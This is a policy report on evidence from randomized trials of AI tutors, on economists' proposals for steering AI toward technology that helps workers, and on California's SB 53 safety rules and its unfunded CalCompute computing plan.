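Students' use of the tutor does not easily explain Maryland's result. Across all courses, final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with access to the tutor, which Liu and colleagues report as only weakly significant. If the entire drop came from the 15 percent of students who used the tutor, their grades would have fallen by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the low use alone makes the findings implausible.

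Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. Recorded online participation, such as quizzes and discussion posts, was 0.90 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor. If instructors give credit for taking part, grades could fall by more than learning did. But for this explanation to hold, students who never opened the chatbot would also have had to participate less, and it is unclear why they would. There were only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders in one group could also have shifted the average. The trial was a good reason to hesitate before giving this chatbot to 40,000 students, but it is weak evidence that AI tutors in general lower grades.

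By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students gained 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed their own uses of AI for their classes. Like the result from Sierra Leone, this suggests that AI helps more when a teacher has planned how the class will use it.

Average results can also hide differences between pupils. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who began one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for a pupil who began one below. Google & Fab AI acknowledge this and say they want weaker pupils to gain more. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to university. A school that buys an AI tutor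 to help weaker pupils catch up could therefore raise its average while widening the gap between its stronger and weaker pupils.

### Who had a stake in the results

Google sells Gemini and helped run the trial that favoured it, but the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. An outside company also wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The size of the gain is still uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

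Khan Academy gave the Tennessee researchers data and advice but did not fund the trial. Khan says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organization also had no part in designing or running the trial. He chooses to "anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That figure is legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy the program should also consider the estimate of 0.06, which includes pupils who left the remedial sessions during the study.

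The University of Maryland had reason to want the chatbot to succeed. The official who had overseen its pilot said before the study that "anecdotal reports have been pretty good", according to the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. He and the provost both co-wrote the study. The result may be wrong, but probably not because anyone wanted the tool to fail. It also shows that a university can learn little about a tutor from favourable anecdotes.

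### Evidence tiers for school spending

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US federal law on school funding since 2015, already sorts the evidence for a school programme into four tiers, and this rule could be applied to trials like these.

| Tier | What the programme needs | Example for a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-run experiment with a statistically significant benefit | Classes draw lots, and those that get the tutor learn more |
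| 2. Moderate | The same, from a quasi-experiment | Classes that chose the tutor learn more than similar classes that did not |
| 3. Promising | The same, from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between pupils | Pupils who use the tutor more score higher, after accounting for earlier scores |
| 4. Rationale | Research that suggests it should work, and an effort to study its effects | Earlier studies found that hints help, and the school plans to track scores |

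Schools can spend federal school improvement money, which supports the lowest-performing schools, only on programmes in the first three tiers. Several other federal grants also accept the fourth tier, and schools can spend local money on programmes that meet none of the tiers. The three-tier limit applies to roughly $1.3 billion a year, well under 1 percent of the more than $900 billion that American public schools spend.

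The tiers seem to have had a modest effect even on software that schools use widely. LearnPlatform, a company that tracks educational software, found in 2023 that only about a quarter of the 100 most-used products had published research that met any of the four tiers. Most states gave schools advice about evidence, but few made them choose from an approved list. Schools also lost help in judging studies in early 2025, when the federal government cancelled many research contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which reviews education studies, and laid off most of its staff.

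The third tier is also lenient. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. Barshay points out that the more frequent users may have been keener on maths. Yet a study of this kind could qualify Goblins as "promising", which would let a struggling school buy it with school improvement money.

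Top-tier status can also be misleading. Under the statute's wording, the Tennessee trial could qualify Khan Academy with Khanmigo as having strong evidence, even though Oreopoulos and Low find that the test score results can be explained without the AI tutor. Federal guidance recommends a large sample from more than one site, which a trial in a single school district might not satisfy, but the guidance is not binding.

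The statute also requires only one good study and does not set a minimum size for the benefit. If researchers run 20 separate trials of a useless tutor, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a gain by luck that meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The company could cite that trial and leave out the other 19. A better rule would require companies to disclose every trial they have run or paid for, with the size of the effect and the kind of pupils who took part.

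### Purchasing rules or approval before sale

A government could instead require companies to prove a tutor's benefit and get approval before offering it, as it does for new high-risk medical devices. This requirement would include apps that parents buy and free chatbots that teachers adopt, which spending rules do not cover. Schools would also not have to read the research papers themselves.

But a regulator would be approving the software, while the results depend heavily on how a school uses it. Gemini might pass based on the lessons in Sierra Leone and then do nothing for pupils in a school that only hands out passwords. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, found that nearly half of the primary school pupils left to use an AI reading program by themselves never used it, even with session time set aside for it. A school district knows its own timetable and teachers,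 so it can judge better than a regulator whether a trial resembles its classrooms.

As with medical devices, requiring trials of AI tutors before sale would be hardest on small developers. The case for requiring trials is also weaker than it is for medical devices, because a school can stop using a poor tutor at the end of term.

An ineffective AI tutor wastes pupils' time, which is worth more than the software. Oreopoulos and Low put the price of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per pupil per year. Using it for half an hour a week over a 36-week school year takes 18 hours of each pupil's time. A district with 10,000 pupils would spend $150,000 and use 180,000 hours of pupils' time. Purchasing rules often get stricter as contracts get larger, so a cheap or free tutor may escape scrutiny. For tutors, it would make more sense to base these rules on how much class time the software takes.

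Purchasing can also produce evidence. A district could give a tutor to a randomly chosen half of its classes and compare scores on its existing tests before buying it for the rest. Maryland ran a similar trial, and Palmer reported in October that the university was still holding off on a wider launch. The university chose to do this, but a state could make such a trial a condition of its grants.

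Small districts would struggle to do this alone. A simple comparison needs about 230 pupils in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, and more than 4,000 to detect a gain of 0.06. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces these numbers, but classmates sharing a teacher increases them. Several districts could pool their results, or the state could run the comparison for them.

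The strongest objection to any such rule is that trials are slow and AI models change every few months. Maryland's chatbot used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and the results came out in October 2026. A rule that required a new trial for every new model would leave schools always using old ones.

Some researchers have found ways to test AI tutors faster. Google published its results about six months after the lessons ended. It also allowed Gemini to be updated partway through the trial, as it would be in any classroom, so the trial tested a way of teaching with Gemini more than it tested any single version of the model. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Researchers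 can use a test like this to learn quickly whether a new model explains things well, but not whether 12-year-olds will keep using it until the end of the school year.

Newer models also may not solve the problem in Tennessee, where most pupils rarely asked for help. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A larger redesign might do better. Goblins lets pupils talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, and half of the pupils in Arizona used it for at least two problems a week.

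Evidence that a tutor works should therefore expire after a few years, or sooner if the tutor starts working with pupils in a different way, but not with every new model. The Boise company could then update its model every month as long as a quick test showed no loss of quality. It would need a new trial if its tutor switched from giving hints to giving answers.

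## Pro-worker AI: steering through taxes, grants and purchasing

When a school buys AI for its classrooms, it also decides what its teachers will do. A tool that shows a teacher which pupils have misunderstood fractions makes her knowledge more useful, while one that delivers the whole lesson makes her easier to replace. Both kinds are legal, but in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call on the government to encourage the first kind throughout the economy.

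Supporters of pro-worker AI use the term for technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They don't want to stop automation, which lowers prices and frees people from tedious work, but they think companies invest too little in pro-worker technology. In this debate, economists measure public benefit mainly by changes in wages, in the gap between high and low earners, and in workers' share of national income.

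### Five kinds of technological change

Expertise pays well when people need it and few have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but American crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by what they do to the value of expertise.

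| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
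| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people have to do something new | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

A better tool can hurt the person who uses it. If an electrician who wired 10 houses a month at $1,000 each can now wire 15, and competition pushes the price down to $600, her customers pay less but her monthly income falls from $10,000 to $9,000.

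New tasks avoid this problem because nobody is already doing them. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, which helps explain why two centuries of automation have not left workers with a tiny share of income. But the new work doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and office jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree.

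Three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics show how the categories apply to AI. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for certified mechanics. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork, which lets her tackle harder faults but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workforce to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues call only the third unequivocally pro-worker. They say such tools may be rare, so a policy that supported nothing else might have few to support.

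### Why companies might choose the wrong tools

If pro-worker tools make companies more productive, companies should want them without any help. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why they may not.

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. For example, a factory might pay a team $6 million a year when its members could earn $4 million in other jobs. If a machine can do the same work for $5 million a year, the factory saves $1 million by buying it. The team loses $2 million by moving to other jobs, so the economy is $1 million worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. Managers may also automate to weaken a union.

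Developers have their own reasons to prefer automation. The leading AI companies built their businesses on selling it to large firms, and start-ups build what the leading AI companies will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science in which the highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines that exceed all human capabilities.

The evidence that companies neglect pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and what they call an "informal assessment". The abstract of their Brookings paper states that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but the working-paper version says only that they may lead to underinvestment, which fits the evidence better.

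### Nine policy directions

The proposal lists nine policy directions. The last column below, added for this report, gives a rough idea of how much officials would need to know to pursue each one.

| Direction | What the government would do | What officials would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to encourage AI that supports teachers and care workers | Which tools help staff, patients and pupils |
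| Expertise in government | Set up a federal AI team to advise agencies | Whom to hire |
| Grants | Fund research into AI that works well with people | Which research is promising |
| Competition for excellence | Offer prizes instead of buying to a fixed specification | Which results deserve a prize |
| Tax code | Tax hiring and training at the same marginal rate as equipment and software | The tax rate on each |
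| Antitrust | Scrutinise mergers and predatory pricing by dominant AI firms | Which conduct harms competition |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how employers use AI, and update safety rules | Who speaks for the workers |
| Expertise theft | Give people more control over the use of their work to train AI | Whose work a company used, and what it was worth |
| Licensing | Let workers with fewer credentials do more with the help of AI | Which tasks they can do safely |

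The tax proposal requires the least foresight, because officials could equalise the rates on labour and machines without predicting anything about AI. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective American tax rate was at least 25 percent on labour but only about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. If these rates are simply added to cost, a worker who could do a task for $100 before tax costs $125, while a machine that could do it for $110 costs $115.50. The firm buys the machine even though it uses more resources. With equal rates, it would hire the worker. To equalise the rates, officials would have to either tax investment more, which might reduce it, or tax labour less and find the money elsewhere.

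### From a subsidy to a hospital's computers

Health care and education come first on the list because the government already pays for much of both. Public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money makes up 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the HITECH Act of 2009 as an example of what can be done with this money.

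1. Congress offered hospitals and doctors payments for using electronic health records, with penalties later for those that did not.
2. Officials defined which software qualified and what counted as using it.
3. Software companies built products that met the definition, and hospitals bought them.
4. The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all of them in less than a decade.

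Some hospitals would have switched anyway, but the speed of the change suggests that the money mattered. It is less clear whether the switch helped the people who work in hospitals, and many doctors complain that the software has added hours of typing to their week. The programme paid doctors to use the records, so software companies had more reason to satisfy the official definition than to save doctors time.

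Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public insurers, could also set payments for care from nurse practitioners who use AI. If a clinic in rural Kansas could bill for such visits, it would have a reason to buy its nurse practitioner an AI diagnostic assistant, and developers would have a reason to build one. Patients might wait less and the nurse practitioner might earn more. But the paper classes this kind of expertise-levelling technology as ambiguous because it exposes doctors to competition, as looser licensing rules would too. The proposed policies therefore have broader aims than the paper's strict category of pro-worker AI, including better access to care and better pay for people with fewer credentials.

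### How much a worker's dollar counts

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) offer a theory of steering that does not depend on companies making mistakes. The people in their model own different amounts of labour and capital and live on what the market pays for them. A technology changes both total output and what each kind of labour or capital earns. An imaginary planner ranks technologies by social welfare, *W*, the weighted sum of everyone's well-being:

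*W* = θ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>(*c*<sub>1</sub>) + θ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>(*c*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here *c* is what a person consumes, *u* is the well-being they get from it, and θ is the weight the planner gives them. An extra dollar adds more to the well-being of someone who has little, so it counts for more when it goes to a poor person, even if everyone has the same weight.

The case for steering is stronger when the government is less efficient at moving money between people. If transfers cost nothing, the government can choose the technology that produces the most and share out the proceeds. Competitive firms would choose the same technology anyway, so steering is unnecessary. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft examines the opposite extreme, where the government cannot transfer anything, and their 2025 version adds transfers that lose some of the money along the way.

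An invented example shows why. An innovation gives business owners 10 and costs workers 4. The planner counts a unit of workers' income three times as much as a unit of owners' income, so the weighted sum is 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, and without transfers the planner would reject the innovation. If a transfer loses 20 percent, the government can take 5 from the owners and deliver 4 to the workers. This fully compensates the workers and leaves the owners 5 ahead, so the innovation is worth having. Full compensation is possible only if the loss is 60 percent or less. At 70 percent, taking all 10 from the owners would deliver only 3 to the workers.

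Steering lets the planner choose a different innovation as well as accept or reject the original. Suppose the alternative gives owners 4 and workers 1, for a total of 5, compared with 6 for the original. For a fair comparison, assume that under the original innovation owners would have to pay enough to leave workers 1 ahead as well.

| Share of the transfer lost | What owners pay | What owners keep: original | What owners keep: alternative |
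|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 70% | 16.7 | Not possible | 4 |

If no money is lost in transfers, owners do better under the original innovation than under the alternative, and workers do equally well under both. Once transfers lose more than about 17 percent, the alternative is better for owners and no worse for workers. This comparison does not depend on giving a worker's income triple weight, so someone who rejects that weight could still accept it.

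For the case without transfers, Korinek and Stiglitz derive a tax on each feature of a technology:

τ = −Σ<sub>h</sub> *F*<sub>hA</sub> × Cov(*u*′, ℓ<sub>h</sub>)

*F*<sub>hA</sub> is the amount by which the pay of a factor *h*, such as manual labour, rises with more of the feature. The covariance is positive if the factor belongs mostly to people for whom an extra dollar counts a lot. A feature that lowers manual workers' pay is therefore taxed, and one that raises their pay is subsidised.

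### Automating a little less

The 2021 draft also applies the theory to automation. Machines do a share *A* of all tasks and people do the rest. The economy's output is (*K*/*A*)<sup>*A*</sup> × (*L*/(1 − *A*))<sup>1 − *A*</sup>, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Owners of capital earn the same share, *A*, of output. If capital is 0.4 and labour 0.6, companies left alone automate 40 percent of tasks, which maximises output. The table sets that output at 100 and shows what happens if the planner keeps automation below 40 percent.

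| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

The first step lowers output by 2.1 units and gives workers 8.5 more. The next lowers output by another 6.6 and gives workers only 4.5 more. In this model, a little steering lowers output only slightly, because the last tasks that companies automate barely raise it, but a lot of steering lowers output much more.

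The planner in the basic model has advantages that no government has. She knows how each technology affects every group's pay, and she faces no lobbying or foreign competition. The model also fixes how much people work, so it leaves out unemployment. It shows when steering would be worthwhile if done well, but real governments would achieve only part of the benefit.

### When labour loses value

The 2026 paper finds that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering first rises and later falls. It rises because workers need each extra dollar more as they get poorer, and it falls because there are fewer dollars of wages left to protect.

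Suppose steering can always raise wages by 10 percent. When the wage is 50 and a worker's dollar has a weight of two, the gain is 5 × 2 = 10. When the wage has fallen to 30 and the weight has risen to four, the gain is 3 × 4 = 12. If the wage then falls to 5, the gain is only 0.5 × 6 = 3, even with a weight of six. By that stage the government should put most of its effort into redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz add that it should increasingly steer technology toward human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

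In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek wants governments to steer AI now to buy time, and to start building institutions that could share income if work stops providing enough of it. One possibility is a universal income that grows automatically as non-labour income does. Acemoglu and colleagues worry less about that future because they consider AGI distant and AI too unreliable to replace most experts. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, so this is the premise most likely to fail. If it does, the nine directions would lose much of their value when workers most needed help.

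Other economists have studied when to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider moving to manual ones. *Optimal Gradualism*, by Lehr and Restrepo (2024), supports a temporary tax on new technologies even if the government also expands the safety net, because the tax helps workers the technology disrupts. Lehr and Restrepo recognise that protecting old jobs may discourage people from leaving them, which is a reason to phase the tax out faster.

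### Evidence from cars and factories

All these theories assume that incentives change what people invent. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the car industry. In a 2016 study, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors sorted car patents across 80 countries into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Fuel prices and taxes differ between countries, and carmakers depend on different markets, so each firm faced a different average fuel price. The study tracked the same firms as their prices changed. A 10 percent higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms with many dirty patents also tended to keep producing them, which supports the idea that past inventions shape later ones.

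In a study more directly related to jobs, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues found that makers of machinery patented more automation when wages for low-skilled workers rose in their markets. That supports the tax proposal, since a tax on labour also makes workers more expensive to hire. It also suggests that trying to help low-paid workers only by raising the wages employers must pay could encourage automation.

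Patents measure invention, though, and a firm can patent a clean engine that it never sells. The results may also not apply well to AI. A government can tax petrol by the litre, but it has no similar measure of how much a tool replaces workers. Electric motors are easy to distinguish from petrol engines, whereas the same language model can power a tool that helps a mechanic and one that replaces her. AI developers may also respond to an incentive without filing patents.

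Developers of pro-worker tools can borrow almost everything from developers of automation, so small incentives might be enough to steer innovation towards such tools. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, by Donald (2025), finds that clean energy can catch up by borrowing knowledge from other technologies, which can prevent lock-in and remove the need for a "big push". *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, by Dugoua and Moscona (2025), stresses matching the policy to the maturity of the technology. Electronic health records already existed when Congress paid hospitals to adopt them. A purchasing programme for an AI teaching assistant that nobody has built yet would be much riskier.

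### Can anyone tell which AI is pro-worker?

The economist Gans doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He argues that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability also makes that capability worth less. By the same reasoning, universal schooling would have had mixed effects because it ended the advantage of the few who could read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

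He also thinks the effects are impossible to judge in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues hope their AI aid for teachers will make teachers' expertise more valuable, but it might instead let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Gans wants economists to first identify something the market misprices, as they did with pollution. Without that, he sees the nine directions as a list of policies the three economists would like anyway.

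*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, adds cases in which predictions about jobs went wrong. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. AEI fears that planners would lock in today's ideas about work, and prefers education, competition and a stronger safety net.

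In *AI*, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, uses "so-so" technology as its main example of what officials would have to predict. Such technology replaces workers without raising productivity enough to create other jobs, and the usual example is supermarket self-checkout. To identify it early, officials would need to know whether a technology will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise productivity, and which later inventions it will make possible. AT&T's mechanical telephone switches displaced many operators, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But later generations of young women found other work, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that the government should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone.

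These critics are right that forecasts fail, but some of their arguments are weaker than they seem. Gans's paradox is not a contradiction, because expertise can become more valuable even as more people acquire it, if demand for it grows. His comparison with schooling is a stronger objection, because it shows that being "pro-worker" in the strict sense is different from being good for workers in general. Ride-hailing apps opened driving to many more people, while the average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the American average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Officials who want to help workers have to decide whether they mean newcomers to an occupation or the people already in it.

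The factory that buys a $5 million machine to replace $4 million worth of labour is one answer to the demand for a market failure, if such cases are common. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument does not depend on a market failure in the usual sense, because an efficient market can still leave some people poor, and compensating them costs money. The telephone operators in EIG's own account are an example, since they lost their jobs and did not share the benefits of digital telephones.

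Officials can sometimes misjudge which tools will help workers and still do more good than harm. If backing a tool gains 6 when it helps workers and loses 4 when it doesn't, the policy is beneficial on average as long as officials are right more than 40 percent of the time. But nobody knows their success rate, and the results may take decades to appear. The laser's inventor called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. These are reasons to prefer policies that need few predictions, such as equal tax rates, and policies that pay for results officials can measure within a year or two. For example, a hospital system could earn a bonus if nurses with a new tool handled more complex cases safely and stayed in their jobs longer, regardless of which tool they used.

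### Lobbies and foreign rivals

A subsidy for pro-worker AI would give every vendor a reason to call its product an assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues approve of an app that guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results by camera. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, which they do not consider pro-worker. The two differ mostly in the employer's intention, which an official can't see in a grant application and which could change after the grant arrives.

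Dickinson's worry that rules end up protecting the largest companies is especially serious for AI. EIG points out that a few large laboratories know far more than the officials who would regulate them, and that the officials' goals are hard to define. Professions also lobby to protect themselves. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work, so it would probably fight the Kansas clinic's payments. And once a company depends on a subsidy, its employees and local politicians will defend it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that China lets most of the firms it subsidises fail, and they are unsure that this would be politically tolerable in the United States.

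Companies would still lobby over the tax code if governments left it alone, because manufacturers and software companies benefit from low taxes on what they sell. But some forms of steering are less open to lobbying than others. A single tax rate for all investment is harder to distort than a list of approved tools, because every vendor can argue for its own product to be on the list.

Foreign competition limits taxes on automation more than it limits subsidies. A furniture factory in North Carolina that pays a tax on robots still has to match the price of sofas from countries without the tax. If it closes, its workers lose their jobs and robots make the sofas in another country. A government could tax imported sofas too, but other countries might retaliate. Hospitals and schools are much less exposed, because patients and pupils need most of their care and teaching nearby. Their lower exposure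 and the public money already in them are both good reasons to start with those two sectors.

Countries that import most of their AI have even fewer options, because they cannot easily tax or fund the research behind it. Their hospitals and schools can still choose what to buy, and if enough of them wanted the same kind of tool, a foreign developer would have a reason to build it.

### What governments have enacted

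American tax law has moved away from the balance that Acemoglu and colleagues want. In July 2025, months before their proposal, Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, and restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, including software development. Employers could already deduct wages immediately, but wages also carry payroll tax. Supporters expect the change to increase investment, which may raise wages. The change also lowers the cost of replacing a worker with a machine, whether or not the machine does the job better.

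The federal government uses its purchasing power in health care mainly to benefit patients. Medicare's ACCESS trial pays clinics for patients' results, whether a clinic achieves them by giving its nurses better tools or by employing fewer nurses.

Connecticut has taken a more modest approach, requiring employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. New York has asked employers about such layoffs on its layoff form since March 2025. These reports could show which occupations lose jobs first, which is some of the knowledge that Gans and EIG say officials lack. But employers decide whether AI was the cause, much as companies in Colorado will judge whether software materially influenced a decision. A company that buys a customer service chatbot in March and dismisses half its call centre staff in October can blame weak sales. Layoff reports also record only the jobs that disappear. To find out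 whether AI is creating the new tasks that the pro-worker case depends on, a state would have to ask employers whom they hired, what those people now do and how much they earn.

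## CalCompute and Apertus: public computing and a public model

Taxes, grants and purchasing rules all leave private companies to build the AI. A government can also provide some of it directly, as it does with libraries and weather forecasts. California has a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and Swiss public institutions have trained a language model called Apertus. The public benefit in both cases depends mainly on whether people can use or examine AI that would otherwise be out of their reach, and on what they do with it.

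The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets guardrails for the companies that train the most powerful models and also sets out how the state should plan CalCompute, its public computing cluster. Legislators passed both parts in one vote but treated them very differently.

### Safety rules for the largest developers

The guardrail half of SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades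 control.

A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

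The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the publishing and reporting rules. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. Whistleblowers can sue the company themselves, and it must then prove to a high standard that it had other reasons for punishing them.

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be. They must describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and they break the law if they ignore that plan. Coglianese and Crum would call this a leash. A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, but it has to publish the weaker promise and justify the change.

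An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). The final text only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, SB 53 also does not make large developers liable for the harm their models cause, unlike the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

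The company must list a new model's intended uses in its report, but it does not have to show that the model is good at any of them.

### A computing plan without a budget

CalCompute is meant for people who cannot afford to train or study large models. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reports that the biggest technology companies have hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs, while academic researchers, whose work led to today's models, can no longer afford to build the most advanced ones.

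Suppose a university team in Fresno wants to train a model that forecasts wildfire smoke for every town in the valley. It needs 64 advanced chips for 90 days, or about 138,000 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, that would cost between $275,000 and $415,000. A public cluster might help this team in a way that the safety rules in SB 53 do not.

| | Safety rules | CalCompute |
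|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Developers of the most powerful models | A consortium of 14 people |
| What they have to do | Publish plans, report incidents, protect staff | Write a report on how to create the cluster |
| When | At each release and after each incident | By January 1, 2027 |
| State money | About $3.2 million proposed for 2026–27, plus one salary | Nothing until the legislature provides it |
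| If they do nothing | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty |

The CalCompute half is also worded much more loosely. The cluster should support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by encouraging research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. Legislators name medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science in SB 53's opening findings as fields where AI could help Californians, but the CalCompute section does not reserve any computing time for them. It leaves the consortium to recommend how to choose users and projects.

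The statute is firmer about ownership, requiring CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. Legislators therefore ruled out an entirely rented cluster before anyone had compared the costs, although the consortium's report must include a cost analysis.

The section of the law that creates the new consortium has no effect until the legislature funds it. The Governor of California's (2025) announcement nonetheless lists the consortium, under "Innovation", as something the law establishes. The responsible state agency estimated that the planning report would cost $2.5 million, less than the state proposed to spend on the safety rules in one year.

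Officials did ask for money for the safety rules. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) considered requests for $618,000 and two jobs at the Office of Emergency Services, and $2.2 million and eight jobs at the Department of Justice. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) also includes $360,000 and one job at the Department of Technology. Eleven jobs is a serious effort compared with the 0.4 of a job that Colorado assumed for its AI law. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the Office of Emergency Services' request.

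The April agenda also covered the Government Operations Agency, which would house the consortium, and none of the agency's requests was for CalCompute. In July, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) listed the university's new one-time spending, and no item of $9 million or more was for the cluster. Construction money is therefore unlikely to have come through the university, though a smaller sum for the report could have.

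The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, listed the funding and the appointments as pending in spring 2026. A private nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute has tried to raise about $13,700 to write the report itself, including $3,700 for the use of language models. Its work might inform legislators, but it is not the consortium's report.

By late 2026, CalCompute appears to have been only a proposal to draw up a plan. Without the money, the January deadline does not legally bind anyone. Even if the consortium met and finished its report, it would then dissolve, and the legislature would have to decide separately whether to build anything. New York's closest equivalent, Empire AI, is a $400 million programme.

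CalCompute, though unfunded, may be safer legally than California's transparency duties for frontier developers. Bullock thought that a federal law pre-empting state AI rules would probably cover those duties. Pre-emption would be much less of a threat to CalCompute, because a state that buys computers for its own university is not regulating anyone.

### Campuses that did not wait

California's universities and colleges have started to share computers without CalCompute. SDSC (2026), the supercomputer centre at UC San Diego, describes a network called CENIC AIR with 1,044 GPUs and equipment at more than 20 campuses. Each college buys and keeps its own machines, and SDSC and its partner CENIC do the specialised work of running them. *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges are also designing AI products to rival ChatGPT.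 The University of California and the community colleges are discussing an expansion, though they still work with commercial providers.

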